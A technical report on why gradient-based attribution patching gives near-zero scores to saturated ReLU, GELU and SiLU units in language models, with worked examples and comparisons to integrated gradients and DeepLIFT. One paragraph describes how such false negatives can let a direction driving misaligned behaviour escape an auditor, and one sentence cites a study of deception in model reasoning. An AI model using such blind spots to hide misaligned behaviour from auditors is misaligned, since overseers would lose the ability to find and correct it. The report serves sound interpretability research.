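# Gradient saturation in ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU units as a source of attribution false negatives

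## What does attribution patching estimate, and what is a false negative?

Attribution patching estimates how much each component inside a language model contributes to some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right city. It is fast because it relies on a single gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to tiny changes inside the model. But the estimate can be badly wrong. Many components contain a function that is flat over part of its range, and a component on a flat stretch is said to be saturated. Its gradient there is close to zero, even where a larger change would alter the output a great deal, so attribution patching gives it a score near zero. When the component does matter to the behaviour, that score is a false negative.

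### Units and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and updates that vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The layers alternate between attention, which moves information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which work on each position separately. A final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

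The MLP block is where the trouble studied here arises. In its plain form, as Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes it without bias terms, the block computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \phi(xW_1)\,W_2$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at one position and $\phi$ is the activation function, a fixed curve such as ReLU or GELU that acts on each number separately. The block is easiest to think of as a row of independent units (also called neurons). Unit $j$ multiplies the stream by its own column of $W_1$ to get a single number, its pre-activation $z_j$. The activation function turns that into the post-activation $a_j = \phi(z_j)$. The unit then adds $a_j$ times a fixed vector, its row of $W_2$, to the stream. Everything the unit does to the rest of the model goes through that one number. A block typically has about four times as many units as the stream has dimensions.

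Many newer models use a gated block called SwiGLU, which has three matrices instead of two:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is another activation function, which Shazeer calls Swish. Each unit now has a gate branch (its entry of $xW$) and an up branch (its entry of $xV$), and its output is SiLU of the gate entry times the up entry.

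### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard experiment for finding which parts of a model recall a fact, such as that the Colosseum is in Rome. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one activation with its value from the Louvre run and let the later layers continue from there. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced component carried information needed for the original answer. They repeat this for each component, restoring the previous one to its original value.

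The Colosseum sentence is the clean prompt and the Louvre sentence is the noise prompt. The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Both sentences are in English and both need a location to complete them, so patching a component that responds only to those shared features should change little. If the noise prompt were "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the same procedure would pick out the components that respond to the prompt's language.

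Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, give the definition that the rest of the argument needs. For a component $n$, the patch effect is

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ is the output metric, a single number that measures the behaviour of interest. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the correct next token. Another common choice is the difference between two logits, such as "Rome" minus "Paris". The "do" expression comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter sets the component's value directly. So the formula is the metric with the replacement minus the metric without it. Researchers take the absolute value when only the size of the effect matters.

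The drawback is the amount of computation, because every component needs its own forward pass (one complete run of the model). Kramár and colleagues count $2.7 \times 10^9$ neuron nodes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, since each can be patched separately. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, lists 80 layers and a stream of 8,192 dimensions, with four times as many units per block, and $80 \times 32{,}768 \times 1{,}024$ is about 2.7 billion. At a thousand forward passes a second, one pair of prompts would take about a month. A hundred pairs, the size of one of the test sets in *AtP\**, would take more than eight years.

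### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching replaces those billions of runs with a straight-line approximation. Fix the clean prompt and pick one component. Let $f(a)$ be the value of the output metric when that component's activation equals $a$ and the later layers recompute from it. The ordinary run gives $f(a_{\text{clean}})$, the patched run gives $f(a_{\text{noise}})$, and the patch effect is the difference between them. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

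$$f(a_{\text{noise}}) - f(a_{\text{clean}}) = f'(a_{\text{clean}})\,(a_{\text{noise}} - a_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(a_{\text{clean}})\,(a_{\text{noise}} - a_{\text{clean}})^2 + \dots$$

Attribution patching keeps the first term on the right and drops the rest:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = (a_{\text{noise}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

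The second factor is the gradient, which is the change in the metric per unit of change in the activation, for a very small change. If the activation is 1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the noise prompt, and the gradient at 1 is 0.5, the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. (If the activation is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the product is a dot product.) If $f$ is a straight line between the two values, the score equals the patch effect exactly. If $f$ bends, the score is off by the sum of the dropped terms. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines this error as the true effect minus the first-order estimate.

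Attribution patching needs few passes because a single backward pass gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation in the model. It does this by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the metric back to the input. The full procedure takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts, one backward pass on the clean prompt, and then a subtraction and a multiplication per component. These three passes give scores for all 2.7 billion nodes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the method under this name, works out a smaller case. Patching every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, a 30,000-fold speed-up.

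Kramár and colleagues score a component over many prompt pairs by averaging the absolute values of its scores on each pair. If they averaged the signed scores, positive and negative estimates could cancel, which would add a second source of false negatives.

### Which prompt supplies the gradient

Papers differ on which prompt they use to compute the gradient. Kramár and colleagues use the clean prompt, as do Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Nanda computes the gradient on the corrupted prompt (Nanda's name for the noise prompt) and takes the replacement activations from the clean prompt. Zhang and Wang also introduce the method in this direction. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception in language models' reasoning,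 takes the gradient from the deceptive continuation and the replacement activations from an honest one.

Attribution patching uses the same algebra in both directions, but each direction estimates a different experiment. Patching noise activations into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a toy circuit whose output needs both A and B. The first experiment finds both components because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but the second finds neither because restoring only one has no effect. If either A or B is enough, the results swap. Kramár and colleagues also found that their improved variant of attribution patching did notably worse in the restoring direction on one task, and they had no satisfactory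 explanation.

Direction also matters because a unit that saturates can sit on a flat stretch of its activation function on one prompt and on a steep stretch on the other. If the gradient is taken on the first prompt, it is near zero and the unit is missing from the ranking, whereas with a gradient from the second prompt the unit appears, perhaps with an inflated score.

From here on, this report uses the convention of Kramár and colleagues. The gradient comes from running the model on the clean prompt, and the noise prompt only supplies replacement activations. In Nanda's setup, the gradient comes from the run on the corrupted prompt instead.

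### False negatives and false positives

Attribution patching produces a false negative when a component has a large patch effect but an attribution score near zero, and a false positive when the score is large but the patch effect is small.

Overestimates are easy to find in practice. Syed and colleagues compared attribution scores with measured patch effects for the connections inside a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was fairly weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the scores were on average about twice the true effects. For the worst outliers, they moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start overestimated the total change. A false negative from saturation has the opposite curve, flat at the start and steep later.

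False negatives are worse than false positives because analysts usually go on to check the highest-scoring components. Kramár and colleagues recommend sorting components by the absolute value of their scores, then running real activation patching on them from the top down, a step they call verification. One extra forward pass is enough to expose a false positive near the top. But if an analyst with 2.7 billion nodes checks only the first thousand, they will never measure an important unit at rank one billion. Reaching it by continuing down the list would take a billion passes, which is the exhaustive search the method was supposed to avoid. Nanda also judges false negatives to be worse when attribution patching is used as a search heuristic, and Zhang and colleagues still treat checking the largest estimates as the strong baseline to beat when the number of checks is limited.

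This ranking of the two errors assumes that someone verifies the results. Syed and colleagues build a circuit (a subnetwork responsible for a task) by keeping the connections with the highest scores, so a false positive becomes part of the circuit. Kramár and colleagues point out that even with verification, enough false positives will use up a fixed budget before the analyst reaches components with real effects, so the analyst misses those components too.

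A false negative can make an auditor miss the component they were looking for. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used a first-order score to pick 100 candidate causes of a model's misaligned answers. They worked with dictionaries that typically hold about two million learned directions in the model's activations. A direction that drives the bad behaviour but scores near zero is never tested, so the auditor may clear or repair the model without knowing the direction exists.

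An important component can also score near zero for reasons other than saturation. Syed and colleagues note that some output metrics have zero gradient at the clean run by construction, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own unpatched output, which is at its minimum there. Every component then scores zero, so the problem is easy to notice, and using a different metric fixes it. Kramár and colleagues identify a subtler cause. A component can push the output one way directly and the opposite way through later layers. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can bring the score close to zero.

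The other cause they identify is a pre-activation that lies in a flat region of its function on the clean prompt but not on the noise prompt. Their main example is the softmax in attention, but Nanda had already listed the negative tail of GELU as a place where a linear approximation would show no effect and activation patching would show a large one. Nanda also guessed that attribution patching would do badly on circuits where a few MLP layers matter a lot, because those layers are more likely to be saturated, but called the guesses wild speculation with limited empirical backing.

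## Why did zero gradients lead to DeepLIFT and integrated gradients?

The saturation problem is older than attribution patching. In 2016 and 2017, groups at Stanford and Google raised it as an objection to the standard methods for explaining image classifiers. The Stanford group proposed DeepLIFT as a replacement, and the Google group proposed integrated gradients. Both methods use almost the same arithmetic as attribution patching, but they score a network's inputs, such as pixels or letters of DNA, rather than components inside the model.

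### Gradient saliency and gradient times input

Gradient saliency, which Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2013, takes the derivative of a classifier's score with respect to each pixel and plots the absolute value as a heatmap. A tiny change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot, but the pixel may have contributed little to the score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a forecast of capital, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, for someone who puts \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks more important, but the first supplies \$105,000 of the final \$115,000.

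Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the right contributions in this linear case, but only approximates them in a nonlinear network. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. This is the same as attribution patching with zero as the replacement value, except that the sign is reversed, because the attribution patching score for a clean value $x$ is $(0 - x)$ times the gradient.

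### A ReLU that is off can still carry information

The Stanford group's objection concerned ReLU, the activation function that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. When a ReLU is off, its gradient is zero, but the network's output may still depend on its being off. Their example is a small network with two inputs. When both inputs are 0, one of the network's ReLUs has the value 2 and the network outputs 0.5. When both inputs are -1, that ReLU switches off and the output drops to 0.1. The gradient at that point is zero for both inputs, so gradient times input attributes none of the drop to either input.

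Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reduce the problem to one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The ReLU is on below $x = 1$, where $f(x) = x$ and the slope is 1, and off above $x = 1$, where $f$ stays at 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, yet the gradient at 2 is zero. If 2 is the clean value and 0 is the replacement, the patch effect is $f(0) - f(2) = -1$, but the attribution patching score is $(0 - 2) \times 0 = 0$, a false negative. Taking the gradient at 0 instead gives an estimate of $2 \times 1 = 2$ for moving from 0 to 2, twice the true change.

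Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned the example into a requirement called Sensitivity(a), which gradients violate. Sensitivity(a) requires a feature's attribution to be nonzero whenever an input and a baseline (the point of comparison) differ only in that feature and the network's outputs on them differ.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) had already tested for saturation in a real network, the image classifier Inception. It scaled the brightness of 30 random photographs from zero to full and recorded the score of the winning class. The score flattened for every image, and for most of them it had flattened by the time brightness reached about a fifth of full. The final softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, could not fully explain this, because the scores before it and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too. In a photograph of a camera,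 most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera. Blanking out the areas to the left of the camera and above it raised the score from 0.994 to 0.997.

They hypothesized that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well. If so, we should expect a well-trained network to saturate.

### Integrated gradients

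The Google group's remedy is to average the gradient over a path. Integrated gradients (IG) follows the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and computes, for each feature $i$,

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the change in the output.

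The agreement is guaranteed, because the integral of a slope is the change in height. With several features, the IG scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If only one feature differs from the baseline, its score must equal the whole change, so completeness implies Sensitivity(a). Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the implication holds only in this one-feature case. When several features change, completeness guarantees only that at least one of them has a nonzero score, and a feature that matters can still get zero.

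In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output. In the one-variable example, if the software treats the slope at the kink as zero, 20 points (0.1, 0.2, ..., 2.0) give a score of 0.9 and 300 points give 0.993.

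Averaging also includes gradients from the flat part of the path, which can distort the scores. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients (2020)* found that in ImageNet classifiers, stretches where the output hardly changes can still contribute a lot to the scores. The gradients of individual pixels can be large there as long as their effects on the output cancel. Discarding those stretches made the scores less noisy and more faithful to the model.

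### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT keeps the single backward pass but replaces derivatives with finite differences. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) sets out the version in general use. The user picks a reference input and runs the network on it, which gives every unit a reference activation. The difference-from-reference, written $\Delta$, is a unit's actual activation minus its reference activation. DeepLIFT splits the output's difference $\Delta t$ into contributions $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ from the inputs, and these must add up to $\Delta t$. This property, which the paper calls summation-to-delta, is the same as completeness.

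The calculation works with multipliers, which play the part of derivatives. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it, and multipliers combine backwards through the layers in the way derivatives do:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}, \qquad m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}$$

For a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights. For an activation function, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta x$. This is the slope of the secant, the straight line joining the reference point to the actual point on the curve.

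In the earlier example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, let $x = 2$ and the reference be 0. The ReLU's pre-activation, $1 - x$, goes from 1 at the reference to -1, a change of -2 over a change of 2 in $x$, so the first multiplier is -1. The ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of -1 over a change of -2, so its multiplier is 0.5. The final subtraction from 1 has a multiplier of -1. The product of the three is 0.5, and multiplying by $\Delta x = 2$ gives an attribution of 1. Ordinary backpropagation follows the same steps but uses the ReLU's gradient at $x = 2$, which is 0, where Rescale uses 0.5.

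Rescale and IG agree here, but not always. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because finite differences do not compose as derivatives do once several inputs meet. One such pair is

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

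At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a reference of zero, Rescale gives scores of 1.5 and -0.5 on the first network and 2 and -1 on the second. IG gives 1.5 and -0.5 on both.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and IG correlate very highly on most image and text tasks, which makes DeepLIFT a good and faster approximation to IG. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) tested eight methods that alter the backward pass, including relevance propagation, by randomising the weights of later layers and checking whether the heatmaps changed. Only DeepLIFT's heatmaps depended on those layers as they should.

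The exception that Ancona and colleagues found is relevant to gated units such as SwiGLU. DeepLIFT, as they formulate it, loses completeness when a network multiplies two activations together. In their example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, the output is 1 at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, but with a reference of zero each input gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2. Shrikumar and colleagues had given a separate rule for products in their 2016 paper. It multiplies each factor's difference from its reference by the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. With that rule, each input gets 0.5 and the scores add up to 1, as they should.

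### When removing one input changes nothing

The example that opens the 2017 DeepLIFT paper looks like the same problem. The network adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. For non-negative inputs it computes

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2) = \min(i_1 + i_2,\, 1)$$

With both inputs at 1, the sum is 2 and the gradient with respect to each input is zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change and activation patching on a single input also gives zero. Shrikumar and colleagues present this as a failure of gradients and of methods that perturb one input at a time. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both assign 0.5 to each input.

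However, the zero correctly estimates the effect of patching one input, so it is not a false negative. Judged against activation patching, the 0.5 from IG and Rescale is a false positive. Only setting both inputs to 0 together shows that they matter, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, where either A or B is enough. Finding such components requires a joint change because even a more accurate estimate of the single-input effect would be zero.

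The same network can also produce a real false negative. Suppose $i_1 = 1$ and $i_2 = 0.5$, so the sum is 1.5. Both gradients are still zero. Removing $i_2$ leaves the output at 1, but removing $i_1$ lowers it to 0.5. So a zero gradient cannot distinguish a redundant input from one whose removal would move the network out of its flat region.

Ancona and colleagues generalize the distinction with a property called Sensitivity-$n$. A method satisfies it if, for every group of $n$ features, the scores add up to the change in output from removing the whole group. Removing features one at a time satisfies it for $n = 1$ by construction, and IG satisfies it when $n$ is the total number of features. None of the methods they study satisfies it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. They saw the consequence when they deleted pixels in order of score from the inputs to a handwritten-digit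 classifier. The ranking from one-at-a-time removal lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the IG ranking had the larger effect.

Neither IG nor Rescale corrects the false negative in a third toy function, the minimum of two inputs, which can be written as $i_1 - \text{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$. Let $i_1 = 1$ and $i_2 = 3$, with both references at 0. Setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has a patch effect of size 1, but the gradient with respect to $i_2$ is zero. IG moves both inputs together along the line $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where the first input is always the smaller one, so the second receives zero attribution. Rescale uses only the two endpoints. The ReLU's pre-activation is 0 at the reference and -2 at the actual input, and its output is 0 at both, so the multiplier is zero.

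The RevealCancel rule addresses this case. It splits the change in a unit's pre-activation into a positive part $\Delta x^+$ and a negative part $\Delta x^-$, and measures the effect of each part both with and without the other. For the positive part,

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big]$$

where $x^0$ is the reference pre-activation, and the formula for the negative part swaps the signs. In the example, $i_1$ pushes the ReLU up by 1 and $i_2$ pushes it down by 3. The positive part alone would have turned the ReLU on, and the negative part cancelled that. The rule gives $\Delta y^+ = 0.5$ and $\Delta y^- = -0.5$, and each input ends up with a score of 0.5.

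The sizes of the scores in the three examples, with every reference at 0, are as follows.

| Function and input | Patch effect of that input alone | Gradient times input | IG | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capped sum at (1, 1), either input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of (1, 3), first input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
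| Minimum of (1, 3), second input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

IG fails for the second input of the minimum because of the path it takes. If $i_1$ stays at 1 and only $i_2$ moves from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards. The attribution is then $3 \times \tfrac13 = 1$, which equals the patch effect. Activation patching changes one component and holds the others at their clean values, so a path average has to do the same to reproduce its result.

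Shrikumar and colleagues found a similar result in a trained network. They inserted two short DNA patterns into random sequences and trained the network to recognise, among other things, when both were present. On this task, gradient times input, IG and Rescale all occasionally missed one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it on every layer added noise, perhaps because it passed credit to units that had correctly stayed off.

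Saturation is not necessarily a problem everywhere. In their experiment on handwritten digits, gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, so they conclude that saturation failures are not common on that dataset.

### A test with a network built by hand

It is hard to know which inputs matter to a trained network, and so hard to tell whether a score of zero is correct. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. One of Hao's LSTMs reads strings of the letters a, b, c and d and decides, by counting, whether they contain certain pairs in order, such as an a followed at some point by a b. Each count changes the memory by $\tanh(u)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out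 near 1 and $u$ is a number Hao can choose. Raising $u$ moves the network further into the flat region but barely changes what it computes.

In the string "accb", the only qualifying pair is the a and the b, so removing either one would change the answer. At $u = 8$, where $\tanh(u)$ is 1.000 to three decimals, gradient times input gave all four letters a score of zero. The zeros for the a and the b are false negatives in the strict sense. IG still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$. Hao's results also include a redundant case, "aacb", in which both copies of a get zero from gradient times input. They also get zero when letters are removed one at a time, because either copy can complete the pair.

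Hao also deleted letters in order of score until no qualifying pair was left, using a less saturated version of the same network with $u = 0.7$. On average, this meant deleting 47.5% of the string with IG, 65.7% with gradient times input, 96.1% with a random order and 42.7% with the best possible order.

IG also failed in some cases. The networks at $u = 8$, 16 and 64 are nearly identical, yet their IG heatmaps looked different. In another hand-built network, which predicts the next closing bracket, saturation was so strong that IG gave zeros throughout, like the other gradient methods, probably because the steep part of the path was too narrow for any sampled point to land on it. These results show that saturation can hide every relevant input, but not how often training produces such a network, because Hao chose the weights.

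### Dependence on the reference

The main objection to both remedies is that their scores depend on the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives each input 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Each result is correct for its baseline, and Sarpong and Commey conclude in their survey that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

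Developers of these methods have mostly relied on judgement to choose a baseline. For digit images, Shrikumar and colleagues use an image of zeros, which matches the background. For DNA, they use the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for photographs and a vector of zeros for text, though they acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid text input.

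A poor choice of reference can bring the original problem back. Ancona and colleagues proved results that together imply that Rescale equals gradient times input when the network has only ReLU nonlinearities and no bias terms, and the reference is zero. Every hidden unit then has a reference pre-activation of 0. The secant slope of a ReLU is 1 from 0 to a positive value and 0 from 0 to a negative value, the same as the derivative at that value. A ReLU that is off therefore blocks credit as before. Rescale worked on $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with a reference of zero only because the bias of 1 inside the ReLU turns it on at the reference.

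*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) states the equivalence for any activation function that passes through the origin, which is too broad. Tanh passes through the origin, but at a pre-activation of 2 its slope is 0.07, while its secant slope from 0 is 0.48.

The objection is weaker for attribution patching, because the noise prompt already supplies the reference, and activation patching depends on that choice in the same way. Suppose a ReLU unit has a pre-activation of -2 on the clean prompt and +3 on the noise prompt. The secant slope from a reference of zero to the clean pre-activation is 0. The slope between the two prompts is $3/5 = 0.6$, and multiplying it by the pre-activation difference of 5 gives 3, the full change in the unit's output.

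## Where are ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU units flat, and what does the gradient report there?

Attribution patching uses the slope at the clean value, which is zero for the ReLU unit just described, so its score is a false negative. Most current language models use smoother functions whose slopes are almost never exactly zero. These functions still produce the same false negative, and sometimes the estimate also has the wrong sign.

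We can compare the functions on a single unit with the same pre-activations, -2 on the clean prompt and +3 on the noise prompt. In this example, the output metric is the unit's output, so nothing later in the model can add to the error or hide it. The analyst patches the pre-activation, because patching the post-activation would skip the activation function.

### ReLU

ReLU and its derivative are

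$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z), \qquad \text{ReLU}'(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < 0 \\ 1 & z > 0 \end{cases}$$

ReLU is flat over the whole negative half of the line, so its slope is zero at -0.01 just as it is at -100. At $z = 0$ it has a kink and no derivative, and software usually fills in 0. In the worked unit, the output rises from 0 to 3, but the estimate is $5 \times 0 = 0$. If the noise pre-activation were +300, the patch effect would be 300 and the estimate would still be 0.

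If the noise pre-activation were -1, the unit would be off on both prompts and a score of zero would be correct. Comparing the two pre-activations distinguishes this case from the false negative, where the unit crosses zero between the prompts. Attribution patching loses this distinction because it multiplies the difference between them by a slope of zero.

Some models square the ReLU's output. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, uses squared ReLU in its mixture-of-experts layers, where a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. The slope becomes $2\max(0, z)$, which is still zero for negative $z$. The worked unit's output now changes by 9, but the estimate is again 0.

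### GELU and SiLU

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, start from a randomised ReLU. ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0 depending on the sign. They multiply it by 1 with probability $\Phi(z)$ and by 0 otherwise, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is at most $z$. GELU is the average result:

$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \text{GELU}'(z) = \Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z)$$

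Here $\varphi$ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve. SiLU has the same form, with the sigmoid $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ in place of $\Phi$:

$$\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,s(z), \qquad \text{SiLU}'(z) = s(z)\big(1 + z(1 - s(z))\big)$$

For GELU at -2, $\Phi$ is 0.0228 and $\varphi$ is 0.0540, so the slope is $0.0228 - 2 \times 0.0540 = -0.085$. For SiLU at -2, $s$ is 0.1192, so the slope is $0.1192 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.8808) = -0.091$. Each estimate is the slope times the pre-activation difference of 5.

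| Function | Output at -2 | Output at +3 | Patch effect | Slope at -2 | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | -0.05 | 3.00 | 3.04 | -0.085 | -0.43 |
| SiLU | -0.24 | 2.86 | 3.10 | -0.091 | -0.45 |

Oakland University's *Activation Functions & SwiGLU*, a teaching page, presents SiLU's nonzero slope at -2 as an advantage over ReLU. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient, so training can't reactivate it, whereas a SiLU unit can recover. A slope of -0.09 is enough for training to start changing the unit because training takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Attribution patching, however, computes the gradient once and extrapolates over the whole distance.

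### Why the estimate can have the wrong sign

The negative estimates come from a dip in the GELU and SiLU curves, which are slightly below zero for every negative input. As the input increases towards zero, GELU falls to a minimum of about -0.17 at an input of -0.75 and then rises. SiLU has a deeper and wider dip. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) gives its minimum as about -0.28, near an input of -1.28.

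At a pre-activation of -2, both functions are still decreasing. Attribution patching extrapolates that slope over the full distance of 5, so it predicts a lower output. The actual output falls to a minimum and then rises to about 3.

An analyst reading the signed score would conclude that the patch lowers the metric, when the patch actually raises it. If the analyst ranks units by absolute value, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, the wrong sign does not affect the ranking, but the GELU unit's score is still only a seventh of its true effect. The sign matters more for a component that acts through many units, because its gradient is a sum over those units and the wrong-signed terms cancel correct ones.

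A reversed estimate is at most about 13% of the pre-activation difference for GELU and about 10% for SiLU, because those are the magnitudes of their most negative slopes. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives the second derivative of GELU as $\varphi(z)(2 - z^2)$, so GELU's slope is most negative at $z = -\sqrt{2}$, where it is about -0.13. Elfwing and colleagues report that SiLU's slope has a minimum of about -0.1, near $z = -2.4$.

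GELU's slope is exactly zero at the bottom of its dip. If a unit moves from there to +3, its output changes by 3.17, but the gradient estimate is 0. Unlike the long flat tail, the curve bends sharply at the dip, so the estimate is close to zero only for units that start in a narrow band around it. The slope in this region is within 0.05 of zero only between about -0.88 and -0.65.

Adding the second term of the Taylor expansion doesn't fix the estimate for the worked unit. GELU curves downwards at -2, with a second derivative of -0.108, so the extra term is $\tfrac12 \times (-0.108) \times 25 = -1.35$ and the estimate worsens from -0.43 to -1.78. For SiLU, the second term raises the estimate from -0.45 to 0.17, still far below the actual change of 3.10. Adding many more terms wouldn't help SiLU either, because its Taylor series around -2 converges only within a distance of about 3.7 and the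 noise value is 5 away.

### How flat the tails are

GELU and SiLU give similar estimates at -2 but very different ones at -5. GELU's slope at -5 is about -0.000007. If the noise pre-activation is again +3, the output changes by 3.00 but the estimate is -0.00006, which is hard to distinguish from the score of a unit that does nothing. SiLU's slope at -5 is -0.027, which gives an estimate of -0.21 for a true change of 2.89.

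| Pre-activation | ReLU slope | GELU slope | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| -8 | 0 | about $-4 \times 10^{-14}$ | -0.002 |
| -5 | 0 | -0.000007 | -0.027 |
| -3 | 0 | -0.012 | -0.088 |
| -2 | 0 | -0.085 | -0.091 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.012 | 1.088 |

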